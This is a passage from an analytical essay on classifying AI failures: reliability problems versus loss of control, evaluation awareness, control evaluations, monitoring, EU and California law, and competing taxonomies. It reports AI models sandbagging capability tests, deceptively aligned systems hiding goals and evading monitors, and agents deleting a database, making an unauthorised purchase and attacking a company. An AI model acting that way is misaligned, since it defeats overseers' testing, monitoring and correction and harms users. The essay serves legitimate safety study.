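Evaluation awareness threatens the second assumption. Suppose a system would misbehave in some real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Only the tests it fails to recognise then provide any evidence. If it recognises a share *r* of them, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about:

3/(n × (1 − r))

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound changes as follows.

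| Share of tests recognised | Tests that provide evidence | Upper bound on misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| All | None | None |

In practice the engineers wouldn't know which row they were in. Unlike the engineers with the lamps, they couldn't solve the problem just by running a wider variety of tests, because the system might recognise those too.

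Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them around. Monitoring AI systems in use, as well as in the laboratory, would help in the same way. But regulators could still recall the cars after the pollution was discovered. If the first real sign of an AI system's misalignment is an act that nobody can reverse, monitoring will reveal it too late.

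Volkswagen's engineers also wrote that software on purpose, but there is some evidence that AI models can treat tests differently without anyone programming them to. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. According to Casper and Mindermann, the testing company Apollo Research found that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence about the alignment of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

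That finding is a reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. A model can mention a test and then behave exactly as it would have otherwise. It may also mistakenly believe it is being tested, as when Claude Mythos 5 took real systems for a simulation. Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests, and they suggest removing the cues that give tests away. The evidence is enough to support the second premise, which is only that a misaligned system *may* behave differently.

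Developers can avoid relying on the assumption by running a control evaluation. As Shah and colleagues describe it, testers train or instruct a model to attempt something harmful, then see whether the safeguards around it hold, so nobody has to guess whether the model would have tried this on its own. The main weakness is that testers may not think of everything a more capable system would try, so a clean result becomes less reassuring as models improve.

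### When a repair for one failure worsens the other

Shah and colleagues' first remedy for mistakes is to make systems more capable, but this may make a wrong goal more dangerous. In their account, a deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal that its developers don't want and hides this from them. Deceptive alignment has three ingredients: the ability to plan ahead, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. They think the ability to plan ahead is very likely to arise as models improve. They are least sure that misgeneralisation will produce long-term goals, and they hadn't yet seen it do so.

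Penalties are another example. Penalising false answers usually makes a model give fewer of them, but penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may either stop the misbehaviour or teach the model to avoid the monitor. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may not want to train on the monitor's verdicts. The contrast isn't perfect, since the model in the *KARL* experiment avoided a penalty for wrong answers by becoming vague, though readers can usually spot a vague answer easily.

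Remedies for misalignment can fail against mistakes. Shah and colleagues want overseers to learn everything that a system "knows" about its own output, perhaps by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. This could let overseers catch a system that was concealing a side effect, but it wouldn't help if the system designed a new compound and didn't "know" that the compound was destructive.

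However, their division between mistakes and misalignment doesn't match the International Report's sub-headings. They count a system as misaligned if it does harm because of a flaw in the system or its training, and their examples include a loan-assessment tool that is biased against minority groups. The health tool would therefore probably be misaligned by their definition, although nobody worries that it behaved well only in tests. Concealment is a problem with systems that can recognise oversight and have some tendency to evade it, a much smaller group than all systems with a wrong objective.

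### Reliable systems that aren't safe

Dobbe disputes the argument's assumption so far that people make AI safe mainly by improving a model or measuring how often it fails. He accepts that engineers can assess reliability, a property of a component, by looking at a model alone, but safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, their procedures and their working environment. He takes two lessons from Nancy Leveson's work on accidents about how reliability and safety are related.

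High reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition has become more accurate, which can help malicious users persecute people more effectively. Weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because people designed the rest of the system to cope with the errors. Crews can update forecasts with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

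A critic could set aside the facial recognition example because it involves malicious use, which the malfunction category excludes. The health tool, which accurately predicted costs, illustrates the same point without malicious use.

Dobbe's distinction does not fit well with either of the International Report's sub-headings. "Reliability challenges" suggests that a system becomes safer as it makes fewer errors, which is often true, but not if people stop checking because errors have fallen, or if the system was doing the wrong task all along. "Loss of control" draws attention to a model's capabilities and inclinations, but a misaligned model with no access to anything important may do as little damage as a bad forecast in a well-run cockpit.

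Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate the second point when they write that the risk of loss of control also depends on how critical the systems around a model are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. On similar grounds, Shah and colleagues plan a second line of defence in which a company restricts its own model as it would an employee who might be disloyal. They do think that someone can judge whether a model is misaligned by examining it, whereas judging mistakes requires looking at how people use it. This is compatible with Dobbe's view, since a misaligned model is not the same thing as an unsafe system.

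The comparison with aviation is limited because hazards such as storms don't respond to safety procedures. Procedures that cope with random errors may fail against an AI that does respond to them, so people who examine the whole system still need to ask whether part of it might work against the rest.

Dobbe concludes that for many safety-critical uses, it would be better to build simpler systems that engineers can analyse than to use general-purpose AI. A hospital or a power company could follow this advice, but it would have done less to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a developer's own tests of a general-purpose model.

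### Remedies for each, and for both

The remedies in the 2026 International Report differ a good deal between its two sections on malfunctions.

| Approach | For reliability failures | For loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training | Train on difficult inputs; refine models to be more factual or reason better | Vary the training environment so that models learn the intended goal |
| Add another component | Let the model look up documents before it answers | Use AI that makes predictions but pursues no goals to check what agents do |
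| Look for problems | Run pilots in a sandbox, an isolated environment where errors do little harm | Study a model's internal workings; read its written reasoning for warning signs |
| Limit the damage | Monitor how agents use tools and deal with one another | Build safeguards that hold even if the model tries to undermine them |

Bengio and colleagues consider neither list adequate and describe alignment as an open scientific problem. The first two rows support the critics, because letting a model look up court cases has very little to do with giving it the right goal. The remedies in the last two rows are more alike, since a sandbox and a log of an agent's actions are useful whether the agent makes a mistake or disobeys its instructions.

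Limited permissions are probably the most useful shared remedy. If an AI legal assistant can draft a brief but can't file it, a lawyer has a chance to catch an invented precedent. An agent without the password to a folder can't open it, whether it misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. Limiting permissions would also remove some of the opportunities that loss of control requires. But the limits make agents less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them. They also work only if they are real, and OpenAI's agents weren't truly isolated in July 2026.

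Staged deployment works best against mistakes, which tend to appear at a similar rate under similar conditions. If a system is misaligned, its good record at low stakes is weaker evidence of how it will behave at higher stakes. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that has learned to get its code accepted instead of writing good code. It performs well, so its developers give it more access and less supervision, which lets it release code without review. In that story, the gradual increase in trust creates the danger. Stages still help if each one has its own safeguards and nobody treats success at one stage as proof about the next.

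Monitoring can also cover both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues propose that a system requiring little compute check everything and pass suspicious cases to a more capable system that requires more. For ordinary errors, the main worry is that the monitor will miss them. If the monitor is an AI model, developers also have to consider whether it might be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees.

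Incident reports can help others avoid a fault only after someone has noticed it, and the health tool's patients had no way to notice. For loss of control, the valuable reports are about near misses, since a report after an irreversible failure comes too late to prevent it.

These four remedies all limit the effects of a failure, whatever its cause. Remedies that remove the cause are mostly specific to one kind of failure. This suggests that the broad heading suits some readers better than others. A law firm that buys access to a model can't retrain it or study its internal workings, so it has to rely mostly on permissions and monitoring to deal with any malfunction. The model's developer can do more, and needs both kinds of remedy.

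### How researchers divide the work

The Singapore Consensus organises research without choosing between the two views. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write it. Its four parts follow the order in which people deal with a risk: assessing it, developing safer systems, controlling systems once they exist, and making society resilient to the failures that still occur. Casper and Mindermann added the fourth part in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

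Everyday and extreme failures appear side by side in most of this scheme. A section on truthfulness, for example, covers both accidental errors and deliberate dishonesty. Casper and Mindermann define dishonesty as asserting something that conflicts with what the system internally "believes", and incompetence as failing to form an accurate belief. Researchers can sometimes investigate which of the two caused an error by looking inside the model for signs of what it represents as true. Better information might help a chatbot that invents a legal precedent without representing it as false, but it probably won't help one that does represent it as false.

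Loss of control has its own section only under risk assessment. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing it as more prediction than measurement, because researchers can test component abilities, such as copying a model to another computer, but can't observe the full event. The companion report on AI agents doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. Its ten principles include giving agents as few privileges as possible, keeping records of what they do and making sure people can interrupt them.

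This arrangement fits the evidence on remedies fairly well, since the two kinds of failure differ most in assessment and least in control. But it is a list of research priorities written to attract broad agreement, so it doesn't prove that a division by stage works better than one by type of failure. Casper and Mindermann also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, the obstacle was getting companies to use a remedy they already had.

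### How the law divides them

Legislators have mostly written separate rules for everyday failures and loss of control. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk AI systems appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to state how accurate they are. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare or helping a judge research the law. A chatbot that helps a lawyer write a brief isn't on the list, so Article 15 wouldn't cover the most familiar of the five test cases. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

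Article 55 places different duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks, and an accompanying code of practice explicitly includes loss of control. (The International Report uses "systemic" differently, as Bengio and colleagues note.) These duties have applied since August 2025, so the EU has rules on the hypothetical failure in force years before its accuracy rules take effect, though older product laws still cover some everyday cases.

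The two sets of rules overlap where the remedies do. Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents and design the systems so that a person can stop them. Neither obligation depends on why the system went wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading the control of its developer or user as one possible cause. The law doesn't cover false citations or biased scores unless they cause harm on that scale.

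Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that clause wouldn't cover it. Another clause might be more relevant. It covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawmakers who separate extreme failures from common ones still have to decide how to treat overreaching agents.

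The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely doesn't distinguish between types of AI failure. It covers products, including AI and other software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A court could therefore hold a developer liable for an injury without deciding whether the system made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

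The type of harm matters more under the directive, which covers death, injury, and damage to some property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. A client who lost a case because of an invented precedent would have to sue under some other law, and so would a patient whom a biased tool treated unfairly but did not make ill.

Liability is a reasonable shared remedy for failures that leave behind a claimant, a court and a company able to pay. It also encourages developers to take care in advance, but only to the extent that they could pay for the damage. If $10 billion in claims would bankrupt a company, it has no more to lose from a failure that does $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the worst failures.

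## Alternative ways to divide the category

Engineers and lawmakers often handle false citations and uncontrollable systems separately, regardless of how reports classify them. Several researchers have proposed classifications that make this separation explicit or divide AI failures in other ways. They disagree about which criteria to use, such as what information the system had, how much damage it did, what caused the failure or who is to blame.

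A scheme is useful only if people can apply it. Two people who read the same incident report should usually choose the same label, and they shouldn't need facts that nobody has, such as what a model was trying to do. Some overlap between categories is harmless, but if most cases fit several categories, readers learn very little from the labels.

### Sorting by what the system knew

Google DeepMind's safety plan divides risks into four areas. Shah and colleagues call a harm misuse if a user deliberately tells the system to cause it, against the developer's wishes. It is misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm the developer didn't intend, and a mistake if the system didn't know its output would do harm. Structural risks are harms that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safeguards.

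This scheme divides loss of control as well as the malfunction category. A system that undermines its overseers without anyone asking it to is misaligned. People who gradually hand political and economic responsibilities to AI create a structural risk. A user who orders a system to resist all control is presumably misusing it. The last two cases fit the word "malfunction" worst, and the scheme has a sensible place for both.

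It is hard to decide what a system "knows", and Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They ask whether the reason for a harmful output lies inside the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it, or outside, in facts that nobody gave it. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who happens to be at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the chatbot had no information about the funeral. But a trading system that "honestly believes" its insider trading is legitimate is misaligned if training rewarded it for fraud that nobody caught. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it.

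Under this definition, identical outputs can belong to different areas. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is an AI system that suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, because it treated a joke as serious advice. If a probe could detect from the model's activity that the text was a joke, the same suggestion would arguably be misalignment. Shah and colleagues also treat a confident answer that the model "knows" is wrong as misalignment, so a lawyer who receives an invented precedent and can't run a probe can't tell whether it is a mistake or misalignment.

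The image classifier is also hard to place. Training taught it to rely on features that change with the lighting, so it mislabels pictures for a reason inside the system that its designers wouldn't endorse. Read literally, the definition makes it misaligned. But the paper also attributes mistakes to a lack of ability or information, and most people would describe a classifier that fails in the evening that way.

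Shah and colleagues anticipate some of this, saying that their four areas are "not a categorization". They expect real cases to mix them, as when a misaligned system gets a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer would then use the remedies for both misuse and misalignment. This works well for a company planning its defences, which can take precautions in several areas without classifying incidents, but less well for someone who has to record what happened.

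Other schemes separate accidents from loss of control without asking what a system knew. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) surveys earlier classifications, including one that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2023. That classification divides risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It counts an accident at a careless company as an organisational risk and a system that escapes its makers as a rogue AI. This is easier to apply, but the two categories can overlap because a careless company is also a likely place for a system to escape from.

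### Grading loss of control by degree

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research sort events by how bad they are. They worried that vague definitions would encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor incidents and make real warnings harder to recognise. Their two criteria are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the system from doing more damage and halting any harmful process it has already started. Interrupting the harm does not require reversing damage already done.

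The criteria give three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after someone had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but not impossible. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
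- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues don't count deviation as loss of control. They base this on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction.

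They set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a 2011 assessment by the American government, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. They then placed every cost on a scale from 0 to 100:

position = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

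On this scale, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The $1.4 billion line is at 62 and the cheapest scenario is at 71, so no scenario in the sample falls below the line. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small incidents. But they selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about future threats tend to describe large ones, so the sample may reflect what these writers worry about more than what the term means.

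The exact threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. That figure wouldn't have changed the grade of any of the 12 scenarios, but it could change the grade of a real incident.

A larger problem is that the two criteria turn into one in practice. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. They think the two are close to equivalent for the scenarios in their sample, but they can differ a great deal elsewhere:

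- In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off the American stock market, which rebounded within half an hour. Severity was high, at least on paper, and persistence was very low.
- Any hospital could have stopped using the health tool. But if regulators' usual value of about $10 million for each death they prevent is right, 140 deaths from missed care would have cost $1.4 billion.
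- A program that nobody can delete, but that does only modest harm, is as persistent as possible without being severe. It isn't bounded, because no one can contain it, and it isn't strict, because the damage is far from maximal.

The third example matters most for the malfunction category because the unrecoverable system among the test cases could be like it. That system is unrecoverable because people can't regain control of it, whether or not it kills anyone.

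Most of the other test cases would normally count as deviations. The scale is therefore good at separating an extreme failure from ordinary ones, but it doesn't separate failures by cause. A false citation gets the same grade as an agent breaking a rule to finish its task.

The attack on Hugging Face would probably be a deviation as well, unless its costs turn out to exceed $1.4 billion. That label would usefully correct California's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but "deviation" sounds far too mild for hundreds of agents attacking a company for days. Like an incident tracker, the scale measures outcomes, so it would rate the false alarm of 1983 low. Stix and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, and that control can be lost so gradually that nobody can identify when it happened.

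### Separating causes from harms

A scheme can also mix causes with effects. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the MIT repository. The repository has one classification for the causes of risks and another that sorts their effects into seven domains. They argue that the two aren't cleanly separated, because some of the domains can also be causes. Their example is the seventh domain, AI system safety, failures and limitations.

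The MIT repository's own descriptions support a distinction between causes and harms. Slattery and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities, one of the seventh domain's sub-domains, may cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or system failure. In this description, a capability is a possible cause of harm. A lack of robustness is also a cause: if a car's classifier fails in low sun and the car hits a pedestrian, the harm is the injury. The MIT domains include lack of robustness but have no domain for physical injuries.

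The International Report's malfunction category also mixes two ways a system can fail, hallucination and brittleness, with loss of control, which is a situation people may find themselves in after a failure. The two sub-headings aren't really alternatives, since a failure of the first kind could lead to loss of control.

Stix and colleagues describe how this might happen. They imagine a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control. A malfunction could then trigger it. The malfunction can be either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", where the system stops working as intended for some other reason. As an example of a pure malfunction, they cite early OpenAI models' response to a string of letters that the models had hardly ever processed in training. When asked what the string meant, a model explained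 the word "distribute" instead.

If this account is right, fixing misaligned goals wouldn't be enough to prevent loss of control, because an ordinary fault in a powerful enough system could also cause it. This is perhaps the best argument for studying everyday failures and loss of control together. The 1983 false alarm fits the account well, since it involved no wrong goal.

Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. This argument has two weaknesses. First, they don't estimate the chance of a disastrous malfunction, which could be tiny. If it were one in a million per year, it would take about 700,000 years for a disaster to become more likely than not, so "eventually" could mean next year or, in practice, never. Second, the argument treats malfunction as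 a cause of loss of control, which is different from showing that loss of control is a kind of malfunction.

Gipiškis and colleagues propose two separate lists instead. One contains only harms, such as discrimination, misinformation, damage to critical infrastructure and the environmental cost of running AI hardware. The other describes sources of risk along five dimensions:

- **Intent**, which is intentional, unintentional or partly intentional.
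- **Entity**, meaning whether a human, an AI system or both set off the risk.
- **Failure dynamics**, which separates isolated faults from failures that arise when parts interact, each working as intended.
- **Technical attributes**, which separates what an AI system is able to do from what it does inadequately.
- **Stage**, meaning before or after deployment.

Separate lists of causes and harms are clearly better than a single list for the legal brief and the health tool, because nobody has to choose between the cause and the harm. The legal brief's cause is the model's inadequacy at stating facts, and its harm is misinformation. The health tool's cause is a badly chosen target, and its harm is discrimination.

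Dividing the category by harm works less well for loss of control. The list of harms doesn't mention loss of control or human extinction, so someone recording an unrecoverable system would have to list it under whatever it damaged. The record would then leave out the worst thing about the system, which is that no one can regain control of it. Gipiškis and colleagues say the list isn't meant to be comprehensive, so they could add a category for loss of control.

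Their list of sources also keeps much of the grouping that critics of the malfunction category want to break up, even though they set out to separate causes from harms. Under technical failure, it includes biased training data, inaccuracy and poor robustness, along with reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and rewards that encourage unwanted behaviour. Competence failures, such as the classifier that fails in new lighting, are therefore in the same branch as goal failures, such as the agent that ran past the coin.

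The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, avoids part of the problem by naming only four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hallucination and bias are not on the list. But the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Stix and colleagues point out that "reliably direct" could cover a great deal that already happens. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, made a purchase without permission when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because a systemic risk under the code must have a significant effect on the European market, but the wording could still include them.

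### Several labels for one case

Aviation offers a precedent for using more than one label. Accident investigators have separate codes for component failure and for loss of control in flight, and one accident can have both. An engine failure followed by a safe landing needs only the first code, a stall in a sound aircraft needs only the second, and an engine failure that leads to a stall may need both. Investigators can then count each problem, and how often they occur together, without deciding which is the "real" type of accident.

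The comparison is useful for structuring a scheme but not for defining its terms. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control in aviation can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path or that a remote pilot can't command a drone. Pilots often recover from the first. The International Report uses the same term for something far more extreme.

The MIT repository's causal classification gives each risk three labels: entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the risk), intent (whether the risk was an expected result of pursuing a goal), and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each label has a third option for mixed or unclear cases. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify, 42% came from AI systems and 38% from humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and 62% occurred after deployment.

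These labels are more useful for describing the sources of danger that published lists cover than for separating the test cases. The legal brief and the image classifier are both labelled AI, unintentional and after deployment. The unrecoverable system may differ from them only in intent, and it would get the same three labels if it got out of control through a pure malfunction.

Chin, who also worked on the paper by Gipiškis and colleagues, extends this approach to seven dimensions. Five of them are new or have a different name:

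- **Competency** separates systems that succeed at something people don't want from those that fail at something people do want.
- **Polarity** separates harm from a single AI agent from harm that arises when several interact.
- **Linearity** separates a direct chain of events from one with feedback loops.
- **Reach** is whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to outsiders.
- **Order** is whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or follows from some earlier effect, such as unrest after mass unemployment.

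The other two dimensions are intent and entity. Chin argues that psychiatrists likewise moved towards dimensions because fixed diagnoses couldn't capture complicated conditions. Each dimension also suggests remedies. For example, a company can check its customers' identities to reduce intentional harm, while failures that arise from feedback loops need a method that examines the whole system.

Competency is the most useful dimension for dividing the malfunction category because it directly distinguishes the classifier from the overreaching agent. It also avoids some of the difficulty of judging what a system "knows", since an observer can often see that an agent acted skilfully without knowing why. But Chin applies the scheme only to catastrophic risks, and extending it to everyday failures is difficult in cases like the legal brief, where inventing a convincing precedent is a failure at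 legal research but takes skill at writing plausible text. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly say that a falsehood can be a capability to write fiction or an inadequacy at telling the truth.

Some of Chin's own labels are questionable. Chin gives sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent system wipes out humanity, "internalized" reach, meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. But most of the victims would have had nothing to do with building or using the system. Chin also labels the competency of gradual loss of control "variable" in the paper's main text but "competent" in its summary table. Since even Chin labeled the same risk in two ways, different researchers are likely to disagree fairly often.

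The seven dimensions also produce 192 possible descriptions, since six have two options and entity has three (2⁶ × 3), before counting the cases that Chin marks as variable. A database can handle this many easily because users can search for the label they need, but 192 descriptions are little help to a minister or journalist who wants to know what kinds of risk exist.

### Sorting by responsibility or stage

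Krueger complains that "accident" and "misuse" leave out reckless developers, which suggests sorting harms by who should be held responsible for them. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell did this in a 2023 paper known as TASRA. Chin summarises its six types as diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

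Wilful indifference, the category Krueger was missing, would cover a developer who doesn't want to cause harm but knows that the product probably will. The first type, diffusion of responsibility, fits cases where people gradually hand decisions to AI systems, because no single person chooses the result.

The scheme concerns harm to society as a whole, so it wasn't designed for cases like a single bad brief. If we apply it to the test cases anyway, the classification depends more on what people knew than on what the system did. The health tool was a case of "worse than expected" when its designers chose cost as the target. It would become a case of "wilful indifference" if a hospital kept using it after learning of the bias, even though the program hadn't changed. That distinction helps a court, but an engineer would have to make the same repair in both cases.

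*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, instead sorts everyday failures by the stage at which they occur. Bengio borrowed its table of failure modes for the first edition of the International Report. Under the paper's categories, the health tool is an engineering failure, because its designers chose the wrong target. The image classifier failed after release, when conditions changed. Claims that a chatbot can do a lawyer's research are a failure of communication.

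Dividing failures by stage is practical because different people could have prevented the problem at each stage. It also includes problems that "reliability" leaves out, such as a seller misleading a buyer about a product that works exactly as its engineers expected. But it has no obvious place for a system that evades human control.

### How the schemes sort the five cases

Most entries below apply a published rule to a case that its source doesn't discuss, so other readers might fill in some differently.

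| Case | Shah and colleagues: what the system knew | Stix and colleagues: degree | Gipiškis and colleagues: source and harm | Slattery and colleagues: entity and intent | Chin: competency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief | Mistake, or misalignment if the model "knew" the precedent was false | Deviation | Inadequacy or capability; misinformation | AI, unintentional | Incompetent, mostly |
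| Health tool | Misalignment | Deviation, unless the total harm was very large | Inadequacy; discrimination | Human, unintentional | Competent at the wrong task |
| Image classifier | Mistake, though the definition could make it misalignment | Deviation in most uses | Inadequacy; the harm depends on the use | AI, unintentional | Incompetent |
| Overreaching agent | Misalignment if it knew the limit, otherwise a mistake | Deviation | Inadequacy, capability or both; the harm depends on what it did | AI, intentional if it expected to break the limit | Competent |
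| Unrecoverable system | Usually misalignment | Strict if humanity dies out, otherwise unclear | Capability and probably inadequacy; no harm category of its own | AI, intent unclear | Competent |

No two schemes divide the cases alike. The scale of degrees separates the last row from the others, and competency roughly separates the first and third rows from the rest. One column groups the overreaching agent with the unrecoverable system, and another groups it with the legal brief. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the agent behaved like the unrecoverable system but did about as much harm as the legal brief. A scheme with one set of categories has to ignore one of these similarities.

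The entries that depend on a condition are more of a problem. The first-column labels for the legal brief and the overreaching agent depend on what the system knew, which an outsider usually can't find out. Replacing "malfunction" with "mistake" and "misalignment" would make a database look more precise, but much of that precision would be guesswork.

### Whether two people would choose the same label

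Researchers can measure how well a scheme works by asking several people to sort the same cases independently. Slattery and colleagues haven't done this with outside users. A single reviewer labelled each risk in their database, consulting the team where necessary. Their domains can overlap, but the reviewers put each risk only in the domain that fitted it best. This keeps the counts tidy but hides how often a second domain would have fitted almost as well.

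A simple percentage of agreement would be a misleading measure when one type of failure is far more common than another. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into competence failures and goal failures, and each of them finds 90 competence failures and 10 goal failures. If they agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, the scheme seems to work well. But two people who handed out the labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

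kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Between them, the two people labeled 15 incidents as goal failures, but they agreed on only five. They would rarely disagree about ordinary errors but would disagree about most of the cases that someone worried about loss of control wants to find. A real test could easily produce this pattern, because the great majority of reported incidents in MIT's seventh domain involve a lack of capability or robustness.

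Cost is harder to judge before a catastrophe, when people most need the grade, than after an ordinary incident, though grading by cost looks more objective because people can argue about the same number. Stix and colleagues took only half of their 12 estimates from existing work on the same or very similar events, and made rough calculations for the rest. For some other scenarios, they were so uncertain that they thought an estimate would be meaningless.

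### The case for three categories

The International Report's scheme does fairly well by comparison. A reader can sort most cases by asking whether someone deliberately used the system to cause harm and, if not, whether the system itself behaved wrongly. The first four test cases are malfunctions by this standard, regardless of what information the systems had or how much the damage cost. The reader doesn't have to examine a model's internal activity or choose among 192 descriptions. Two people would probably agree on the label most of the time, although it would be less informative.

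A broad label can also be the most honest choice when the cause of an incident is unknown, much as a doctor may record "chest pain" until tests reveal the cause. A news story may show that an AI agent deleted some files but not whether it misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. An investigator who has only that story can accurately call the incident a "malfunction", but would be claiming more than they know by calling it a "mistake" or "misalignment".

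Defenders can add that the scheme already separates reliability from loss of control, as critics want. Each has its own sub-heading, with its own discussion of evidence and remedies, so a government can treat them differently without a new taxonomy. Bengio and colleagues have also never claimed that their categories exclude one another. Gipiškis and colleagues criticise another scheme for mixing causes with effects, but they also conclude that there is "no obvious best way" to organise a long list of risk sources, and they think that a complete list matters more than its arrangement.

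These are good arguments for a first sorting, but they are weaker once someone has to act. A doctor who has written "chest pain" still has to find out whether the patient has indigestion or a heart attack. The International Report's sub-headings help less with this than they seem to, because reliability describes a type of failure and loss of control describes an outcome. Even if an investigator could prove that the overreaching agent understood its limit and broke it skilfully, the case would still have to go under reliability, along with the false citations.
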